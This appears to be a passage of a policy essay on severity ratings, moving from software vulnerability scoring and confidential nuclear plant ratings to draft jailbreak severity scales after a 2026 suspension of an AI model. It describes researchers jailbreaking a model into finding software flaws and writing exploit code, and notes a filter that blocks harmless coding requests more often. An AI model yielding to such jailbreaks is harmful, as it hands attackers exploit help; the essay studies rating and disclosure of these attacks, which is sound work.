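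If a vendor refuses to list a flaw, the finder can appeal within the CVE program, and another authority can create the entry. Fixing the flaw without announcing it is also risky, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

This pressure works only when outsiders can find the flaw and are free to talk about it. A company that runs software on its own servers can fix a flaw without anyone noticing. Someone who accepts a reward for reporting a flaw may have to agree to keep quiet about it.

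Developers who sell AI models to the public face some of the same pressure, because anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks. But outsiders can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, and few could afford a trial of whether novices can complete dangerous laboratory work with a model's help. A registry could still use the same kind of deadline. A tester who found evidence for a higher tier would report it privately, and the developer would have a fixed time to correct its entry or answer the evidence. After that, the registry would publish the dispute without the dangerous details.

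### The National Vulnerability Database since 2024

NVD relied on contract analysts for its second scores, and their contract lapsed in February 2024. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports a government inspector general's finding that NIST had known for two years that it would need a new contractor. NVD lacked adequate staff until late November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 unprocessed flaws to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

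The inspector general considered much of the scoring unnecessary, because nearly 80% of submissions already included a score. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was also scoring flaws independently. The two agencies had hired the same contractor, which often did the same work twice.

NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer routinely score a flaw that a numbering authority had already scored. Users can ask for a second score by email. NIST still lists every flaw, but it now adds details first to flaws that CISA knows attackers have used, flaws in software used by the federal government, and flaws in critical software (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Critical software includes network monitoring and backup tools (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only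 highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). NIST also set aside the backlog from before March 2026, with no date for processing it.

NIST could hardly have kept up with the number of new flaws. It processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and the backlog still grew. The inspector general expected just over 60,000 new flaws in 2026, but the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research into flaws (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a response by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to the CVE system. As of 1 December, there was no news that NIST had resumed routine rescoring.

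Some security specialists welcome the change. A commentator in SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* advises companies to trust the vendor's score and pay more attention to whether attackers are using a flaw. This is sensible for a company deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether vendors score honestly.

Without the second score, readers can no longer see a disagreement and trace it to one answer, as they could with Red Hat. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that readers may also take a lone vendor score to mean that NVD agrees with it. The study's follow-up likewise counts every flaw that NVD didn't rescore as an agreement. It reports that the share of authorities whose median entry differed from NVD's fell from 48% to 16% after January 2025, but some of that drop may reflect less checking.

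The second score was never a very strong check. NVD analysts handled too many flaws to test each one and worked largely from public information, often supplied by the vendor. If a vendor's description left out how easy an attack was, the analysts could repeat the vendor's mistake. Someone who rated an AI model from its system card alone would have the same problem. But an AI registry would have far fewer entries, so its staff could spend weeks on each one.

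NIST could keep part of the check at much lower cost by scoring a random 1% of new entries, or about 1,000 a year at the current volume. A few hundred of these would probably come from vendors, enough to detect a general drift in vendors' scores but not to judge every vendor separately. Email requests can't replace a random sample, because users will mostly ask about flaws that already worry them.

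Researchers could also use the April change to test whether rescoring kept vendors honest. They could have independent analysts score a sample of flaws from before and after the change without telling them the dates. If vendors' scores fell relative to the analysts' after NIST stopped rescoring, self-interest would be a more plausible explanation than ambiguity, which also existed before the change.

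## Nuclear plant ratings shared among operators

American nuclear operators share plant ratings with each other but keep them from the public, unlike software severity scores, which are open to everyone. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities responded two months later by founding INPO. Its members fund it, and their senior executives sit on its board.

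### How visiting teams rate a plant

These are outside ratings, although many of the raters work for other operators. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the inspection teams of the time, which had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers who joined for that inspection only and couldn't come from the company under inspection.

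The team spent two weeks analysing data from the plant, then two weeks on site. It watched staff at work and put operators through simulated emergencies. It spent another week writing up its findings and perhaps one more reviewing them with INPO's president. INPO then met the company's chief executive to present the plant's strengths, weaknesses and rating. The company had to say how it would fix each problem, and later teams checked whether it had.

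In 2021, INPO changed how it reviews plants. Large peer reviews now alternate with smaller visits, and weaker plants get bigger teams, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which INPO wrote with the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO also follows each plant's data between visits and sends the plant's managers a summary twice a quarter, so a plant can't easily earn a good rating by performing well for only two weeks.

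INPO rates each nuclear plant from 1 to 5 by judgement rather than by formula. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the rating to 1983, when team managers and senior staff first gave chief executives an overall judgement of each plant. A 1 means excellent, and a 5 means that the plant's safety margin has shrunk substantially. INPO's standards often go beyond the law, and it has raised them over time. In 2007 it reported that the number of plants rated 1 or 2 had stayed roughly constant as the standards rose. A plant rated 2 in 2007 was therefore better than one rated 2 in the 1980s. Rising standards make ratings from different years hard to compare, as do moving AI baselines, though those have the opposite effect of letting a more dangerous model keep the same tier.

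### Who learns the result

At the time of the oil spill report, operators learned one another's ratings at INPO's annual conference. INPO's president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room and read out the rating of every site. About 40% of sites were rated 1, 40% to 50% were rated 2, and 10% to 15% were rated 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant rated 4 had to explain the rating immediately. At dinner, in front of everyone else at the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants rated 1.

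INPO forbids members to pass its reports to outsiders or use its information for competitive advantage. When INPO learns something useful to other plants from an inspection, it circulates the lesson without naming the inspected plant.

### What gives a rating force

Part of the penalty is embarrassment in front of 25 peers. Those peers can also offer to lend staff to a struggling plant, because an accident at one company can hurt the others. Public reaction to Three Mile Island held back the expansion of nuclear power in the United States for more than three decades, including for companies that had done nothing wrong. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of INPO, refers to this shared risk.

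Operators also have a financial stake in one another's safety. They insure their plants against damage and lost production through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, so members' premiums pay for one another's losses. NEIL's staff can read the ratings at INPO's office, and NEIL charges top-rated sites less. It also expects members to stay in INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight. By 2011 none had tried to leave INPO. If an accident's harm to the public costs more than the responsible plant's insurance covers, US law makes every reactor operator contribute, up to a cap.

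Sharing losses weakens each member's financial incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose Alder and four other AI developers form a mutual insurer and split every loss equally. Alder could spend $30 million on a precaution that lowers its yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by half a percentage point, which saves $50 million on average. The precaution would be worth buying if Alder bore its own losses, but in the pool Alder keeps only $10 million of the saving and has no financial reason to take it. The other four would gain $40 million between them, so they have a reason to inspect Alder and to cut its premium by something over $20 million if it takes the precaution, but they need a rating they can believe to do so.

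INPO can pressure a company that ignores it by going first to its chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance harder to get. In 2007 INPO said it had never needed to suspend a member. The NRC has more power because it can order a plant to shut down. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

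### Peach Bottom

The best-documented case of a poor rating is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. Austin (1988), writing for the company, sent the NRC a long letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history.

INPO found declining performance in December 1984 and brought the next inspection forward. That inspection, in December 1985, led to a rating of 5. Pate thought the company's managers were defensive and wrote to the chief executive again. In October 1986 the rating improved slightly to 4. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

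INPO had identified a badly run plant well over a year before the NRC closed it, but the rating didn't cause the closure. The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, whereas Pate attributed it to the reports of sleeping operators. Engineers on contract from General Electric had told the plant's owner about the operators' conduct and, when that failed, told the NRC. The oil spill commission also wrote that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown. That may have been the rule by 2011, but in this case 15 months passed between the inspection and the shutdown order.

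INPO had more influence on what happened next. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements probably wouldn't last because nothing fundamental had changed at head office. INPO rated the plant 5 again in September. In December the company at first refused to show INPO the files from the company's own investigation. When it relented, INPO found that the problems were worse than managers had reported. One witness said everyone in the control room had been asleep at the same time, and others mentioned video games and rubber band fights.

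In a January 1988 letter, Pate complained that operators had lost their jobs while nobody in the corporate organisation had been held accountable for the failure. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

Philadelphia Electric could withhold evidence from INPO even though it was a member, had asked for INPO's help and had an idle plant. An AI developer with a model ready to sell would have at least as much reason to withhold files from an industry inspector.

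### Did the ratings make plants safer?

American plants have improved greatly since INPO's early years. In the early 1980s, by INPO's figures, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their former levels. In its section of the 2026 report, INPO adds that far fewer plants now receive low ratings.

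It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to this, because every operator joined INPO, leaving no unrated American plants for comparison. The regulator, the NRC, also changed its methods after Three Mile Island. It replaced its letter grades with a broader assessment of every plant every 12 to 24 months, and in the late 1980s it added a "Watch List" of plants it was concerned about. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the more recent gains to INPO, the companies' own safety culture, and the NRC and its focus on the largest risks.

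Competition is another possible cause. From the late 1990s many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to compete on price. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down. NBER's summary of an earlier version, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011), puts the gain at 10 percentage points. Even the larger gain, at half the reactors, would raise the national average by about 5 points. Output rose by about 28 points between the early 1980s and 2007, so deregulation probably explains only a modest part of the rise.

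A better test would be whether plants improved faster after a bad rating than similar plants did after a slightly better one. Outside researchers can't run it, because the ratings are secret.

### What competition did to safety and sharing

Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in several safety measures at the plants that utilities sold and the plants they kept. Safety improved after the sales, even though the plants generated more electricity. In a shorter article for a general audience, Hausman wrote more cautiously that safety hadn't worsened and might have improved. She pointed out that managers in a competitive market have an incentive to avoid safety incidents. A plant that is shut down has no electricity to sell, and its owner can no longer count on regulated prices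 to cover the loss.

This is reassuring for nuclear power but applies poorly to AI. A reactor with a safety problem often has to shut down, so safety and revenue tend to go together. An AI developer usually loses revenue by taking a precaution, such as delaying a release or tightening a filter, and can sell a dangerous model for months before anything goes wrong.

Sharing also seems to have survived deregulation, though the evidence comes mainly from INPO itself. In the 2026 report, INPO says that operators still promptly exchange details of equipment failures and other incidents, even where they compete, but keep power market data to themselves. Separating the two is fairly easy in the electricity business. Birch Power can't win Alder Power's customers by learning how Alder maintains its pumps, since both sell identical electricity. The separation may be harder for AI developers, because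 a description of how a model came to misbehave may also reveal how its developer trained it.

### The dispute over secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that people speak more freely in private. INPO's teams give chief executives subjective comments that nobody would want to defend in a newspaper or a courtroom. Some are little more than a hunch that a plant's performance is getting worse. Members also agree to avoid using INPO's documents in lawsuits.

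Public ratings give this argument some support. The NRC publishes its own assessment of each plant, and its latest results put 90 of 95 reactors in the top category and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. INPO's private ratings in 2011 put only about 40% of sites at the top, which makes them much more useful for telling a good plant from a mediocre one. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the NRC checks whether a plant is acceptably safe, while INPO checks whether it is excellent.

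The argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't check how rigorous INPO's inspections are. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether a body that the industry pays can be impartial. Inspectors from other plants may also be lenient with a plant whose staff could soon inspect theirs. In 2002, when INPO had been inspecting plants for two decades, the industry learned of serious damage to the reactor vessel's lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio. INPO later called this a defining moment for the industry. The public can't look up whether INPO had lowered Davis-Besse's rating beforehand.

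Publishing a rating doesn't guarantee that it's sound either. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the lowest possible letter grade under the NRC's old system was a C, and Three Mile Island got B's before the accident.

Some confidential records have become public. Pate's letter about Peach Bottom, marked private and confidential, is now in the NRC's public files. The files also include INPO's evaluations of several plants from the early 1980s, which the NRC (2020) lists in its response to a freedom of information request. Anything an AI registry gave a government might eventually become public in the same way, and developers would probably write their entries with that in mind.

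Keeping INPO's plant ratings confidential works as a compromise because the NRC also assesses the plants. Residents near a plant never learn its INPO rating, but they can read the NRC's assessment, and INPO tells the NRC when something is seriously wrong. Without such a regulator, a confidential AI registry would leave the public with no official assessment to read and would have no regulator to alert to serious problems.

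### Which conditions hold among AI developers

Several features of the nuclear industry made INPO easier to run.

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 94 reactors at 54 sites | Holds: a handful of companies |
| Similar technology | A few known reactor designs | Holds in part: related methods, secret details, new models every few months |
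| Limited competition | Identical electricity, at regulated prices when INPO began | Fails |
| Shared costs after an accident | Common insurance, legal liability and public backlash | Mostly just the backlash |
| A regulator behind the industry body | The NRC can close a plant | Weak: no US agency licenses frontier models |

Rivalry among AI developers doesn't rule out a similar system of shared ratings. Officials told Rees that utilities had operated in isolation before Three Mile Island, so some of the industry's cohesion came after the accident. But the utilities had separate territories, and they had just seen one company's mistake threaten all of them.

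The oil spill commission thought offshore drillers could adapt INPO's model, even though they compete much harder than nuclear operators do. It expected trouble over trade secrets and antitrust law, and it insisted on keeping the new body separate from the American Petroleum Institute because the institute lobbied against regulation. INPO doesn't lobby for nuclear power. The planned AI standards body would face the same objection if it also lobbied governments for its members.

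AI developers could avoid part of the trade secret problem by following the example of INPO, which rates how well a company runs a plant. A registry could likewise rate how well a developer tests its models, guards their weights and responds to incidents, and leave out how capable the models are. Rivals would then learn that Alder's security was poor without learning that Alder was about to overtake them. Knowing the latter could speed up a race. The inspectors would still see secrets, so a registry might have to use permanent staff instead of visiting peers from Birch.

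The most detailed proposal for applying this model to AI concerns its insurance half. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout draws on both INPO and NEIL to propose one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover the few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless governments make developers buy this cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it didn't fund the research. A mutual would create the financial tie that developers now lack, but it would have no long record of AI accidents on which to base premiums, so early discounts would depend heavily on inspectors' judgement.

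*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of research on the analogy, lists limits on liability, compulsory insurance and incident reporting among the other ideas researchers have borrowed from the nuclear system. It describes the work on domestic safety rules as quite optimistic. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest, because some of the measures it considers need a trusted outside verifier. That rating applies only to schemes without an independent certifier, and the paper accepts that a consortium with independent auditors might do better. INPO falls somewhere between these two cases because it has its own inspectors, but the companies they inspect fund it and sit on its board.

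## Jailbreak severity scales after the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models because of a single jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. The company and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no common scale for judging it. Two draft scales appeared within five months, both modelled loosely on the severity scores that software companies use. Both give developers a common vocabulary for jailbreaks, but also considerable freedom to underrate jailbreaks of their own models.

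### How one report took Fable 5 off the market

On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and released the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify a number of software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

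Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, sells access to Claude through its cloud service and takes part in Glasswing, but it also builds AI models that compete with Claude. Amazon told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Axios reported no evidence of a commercial motive, and the suspension could have hurt Amazon's own investment. Still, a government that hears about a jailbreak from a rival has to consider whether the rival is exaggerating.

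At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated access to an AI model as an export, and its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested that remote access to software was not one. Harvard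 Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that it is a stretch to call access to the model a release of the technology, because a user who sends a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

### What Anthropic and the government disagreed about

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on 12 June, the day the letter arrived. The company described the flaws as minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop every frontier developer from releasing anything new.

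Anthropic's later tests supported its point about other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research.

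Officials were more worried about the model than about the flaws in the report. One told Axios that no other model reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Both sides could have been right, because Anthropic was judging what this jailbreak had given an attacker and the government was judging what the next one might.

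Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak didn't demonstrate a flaw in Fable's safety systems, and it later called the behaviour routine defensive work. Those claims are hard to reconcile with the list of filter categories it published in July, which puts exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable to block. The tests on weaker models suggest that this exploit code gave attackers nothing new, but they don't show that the filters worked as intended.

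The government restored access for some Mythos partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Accounts of how long the suspension lasted differ because they use different end points. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives a figure of 18 days, from the order to the letter that lifted the controls. Ordinary users waited one day longer, and the first Mythos partners waited two weeks.

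Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. No law required Anthropic to get that approval before the June release.

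After the episode, a developer might lose far more from a severe jailbreak than before. A software company can usually keep selling a product with a Critical flaw while it prepares a fix, but Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks over a jailbreak that it considered trivial. If a government will one day read severity scores before deciding whether to act, a developer has a strong reason to keep those scores low.

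### Anthropic's draft scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites a NIST scientist's proof, published in June, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Developers therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company whose report led to the suspension also helped write the response. Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July. It covers only hacking and scores each jailbreak on four axes.

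Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. Ease of weaponization depends on the effort and skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability depends on how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

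Scorers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because the model revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because no quick fix exists, or because attackers could combine the jailbreak with other unfixed ones.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and made it find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained something new, so the scorer would have gone on to the other three axes and reached a higher level. If a jailbreak today produced the same behavior from the model and the same answer, capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be a CJS-0, because the flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it.

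That result makes sense for Log4Shell, because owners have had years to install a fix. But the baseline is what attackers' tools can find, and those tools can improve much faster than defenders install fixes. Suppose Alder's jailbroken model finds an unknown flaw on Monday, and on Friday Birch releases a model that finds the same flaw for anyone who asks. Alder's capability gain drops to zero, although hardly anyone has fixed the flaw. A scorer might want to raise the level, since Anthropic lists a critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so. The draft doesn't specify whether a scorer can still raise it after the scoring has stopped at zero.

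On Anthropic's own test results, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would also be rated CJS-0. Less capable models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code, so the capability gain was zero. Anthropic's position in the June dispute is therefore built into its scale. That position may well be right, but the score wouldn't reflect the concerns of an official who worried mainly about Mythos's hidden abilities.

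### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only hacking. According to Tom's Hardware, scorers give each of four components zero to three points. Capability gain and capability scope make up the severity of the jailbreak, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Severity and likelihood together produce a rating from low to critical.

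A technique scores zero for scope if it works for only one action or target and nobody can adapt it, and three if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malicious software. It scores zero for deployment if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and three if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort. It scores zero for discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, special access or infrastructure, and three if anyone can look it up.

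The Forum advises against relying on the framework before comments close on 21 December. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks.

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How soon it becomes a problem | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
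| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences | 3: attacks similar to what the model could do without safeguards |
| If capability gain is zero | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Developers use their normal policies and ordinary vulnerability scores |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4, which scorers may raise | Low to critical |

The two scales are very similar, and Tom's Hardware suspects that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, was involved in both but could not confirm it. They differ in what they require for the top capability gain score. On the Forum's scale, the stronger the model, the more a jailbreak has to unlock to get that score. Suppose Alder's model could run an entire hacking campaign without safeguards, and a jailbreak gets it to write expert-level attack code but nothing more. The jailbreak seems to fit Anthropic's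 description of a 4, but it might get only a 2 on the Forum's scale because the model could do so much more without safeguards.

Under a plain sum, an obscure jailbreak that unlocks very dangerous abilities can tie with a well-known one that unlocks very little. For example, a jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain, 3 for breadth and 0 on the other two axes totals 6, as does one that scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. The Forum's framework may handle this problem better because capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should separate the two jailbreaks. Anthropic's scorers would have to separate them by raising the first jailbreak's rating.

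### Who gives the scores and who sees them

Anthropic scores the jailbreaks of its own models. Researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic reviews them. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company proposes using the scores to decide how fast to respond. For a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that criminals were already using to cripple power grids or banks, it would start deploying protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

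Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. But Anthropic judges which ones are significant, so a score that is too low could also keep officials from learning about a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale does not require developers to publish scores or send them to other developers. Unlike the rules for CVSS, it also does not require developers to publish the answers behind a score.

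The Forum wants its framework to become a common standard for developers. According to Kumari, the scores should help organisations find their most serious weaknesses and decide what to fix first. Neither she nor Tom's Hardware mentions an outside scorer or any obligation to share or publish the results. Developers could therefore adopt the same scale without keeping a shared record of their scores.

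Resilient Cyber argues that a scale won't be credible if the companies whose models it covers also own it. It would prefer to hand the work to an established body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security and is already developing a scale for AI flaws. The article's author helped found that OWASP project, as did representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Developers would still have a say there, alongside government agencies, a bank and universities.

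The same article points out that the harm a jailbreak can do depends on how the model is deployed. A technique that may be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot could be a disaster if the same model controls a company's production systems. Both draft scales rate the technique, so they miss this difference.

### How a rival's weak safeguards can lower a score

There is a good case for a moving baseline, because blocking one more model from doing what attackers can already do with free tools adds little security and can hinder defenders. Anthropic's new filter, for example, blocked honest programmers more often in order to stop work that weaker models would do for anyone.

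The baseline is a problem because it includes other developers' models. If one developer protects its model badly, jailbreaks of every other developer's models are rated less severe. Anthropic's June outline counts "other, weaker AI models" as existing tools. Tom's Hardware, explaining the Forum's version, also gives models with fewer safeguards as a reason for a low score.

Suppose Alder's and Birch's newest models can both write attacks that no other tool can produce, and someone has found a jailbreak for each. Alder's scorers note that attackers could get the same attacks from Birch's model, so they give Alder's jailbreak a capability gain of zero. Birch's scorers do the same, citing Alder's model. Both jailbreaks end up at the bottom of the scale, although nobody could have produced these attacks a year earlier.

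This reasoning is allowed only if a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. Anthropic's draft compares the jailbreak with scanners, public exploit software and "comparable publicly deployed resources", a phrase that may or may not include jailbroken models. Safeguards vary widely. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the non-profit FAR.AI found that breaking one model could cost more than a hundred times as much as breaking another. If jailbroken models count, the cheapest one to break could set the baseline for everyone.

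A simple fix would be to leave jailbroken models out of the baseline. In the example, Alder and Birch would then both have to report a large capability gain. Scorers could also name the tools they used for comparison and give a second score against the tools of a fixed year. If only the current score dropped, that would mean the rest of the market had changed rather than the jailbreak.

*Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older scoring system from 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, gives a jailbreak more points when it works on more companies' models. The share of vendors affected counts for a quarter of a ten-point score. If a technique that worked on one vendor in five turns out to work on all five, its score rises by 10 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 2 points. On the scales from Anthropic and the Forum, the same discovery might instead lower each developer's capability gain. 0DIN's rule suits a shared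 registry better in this respect, because developers most need to tell each other about jailbreaks that work on everybody's models. However, it would also give a high score to a technique that unlocks something trivial everywhere.

### Other ways to under-rate a jailbreak

Scorers may raise a level but not lower it, which stops a manager from marking down a finished score. However, this rule applies only after the scorer has added up the four axes, so anyone who wants a lower result can argue for lower scores on the axes first. The rule might even encourage low first scores, since a company can later correct a score that is too low but not one that is too high.

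The breadth score depends on how thoroughly the developer tests. Anthropic's draft gives a zero to a technique that works on a single vulnerability. A developer that tries a new jailbreak on one vulnerability and then fixes the jailbreak can therefore record a zero without learning that it would have worked on fifty. The developer can also affect the capability gain score, because a high rate of false results lowers it and that rate depends on which test prompts the developer chooses.

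A developer can often lower a jailbreak's severity rating by making the reporter sign a non-disclosure agreement, because a technique can score zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The rule has some logic, since a secret technique is less dangerous than a public one, but the agreement doesn't stop somebody else from finding the same technique independently.

Small errors on the axes can add up to a large error in the result. If each CJS level is four times as serious as the one below, a developer that enters CJS-2 for a jailbreak that should be CJS-4 understates its severity by a factor of 16.

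### Bug bounties and the case against self-grading

The most detailed criticism of these arrangements came in August, between the two drafts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers often have no safe way to report a jailbreak, and that those who can report safely must usually accept secrecy and the developer's own verdict. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

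OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside researchers for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted onto a developer's programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit the jailbreak to the developer, which grades it against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, findings and communications. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the agreements also don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

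Developers may have two reasons to rate jailbreaks leniently. They like to boast that their models withstood outside testers, and admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, undermines that claim. A written record of the danger could also help people who later sue the developer for negligence. Legal scholars raised this second problem in 2024, and it applies just as much to a shared registry, because an entry that warns competitors could later be used as evidence in court.

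There is little direct evidence that developers under-grade jailbreaks. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee to act at all. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Ignoring the report was a serious failure, but it was not a false grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite no case in which a developer scored a jailbreak below what its own criteria required. Such a case would be very hard to document while both the criteria and the findings are secret.

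A researcher who finds a jailbreak may want a larger reward or more attention, and a rival such as Amazon may gain from another company's embarrassment. If these interests make finders lean towards high scores while developers lean towards low ones, a fair procedure needs a third party to settle disputes.

### How developers justify their reporting rules

Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any ordinary programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that users can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, or report it as unlawful, but can't describe the jailbreak that produced it or find out whether anyone acted on the report. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences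 can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

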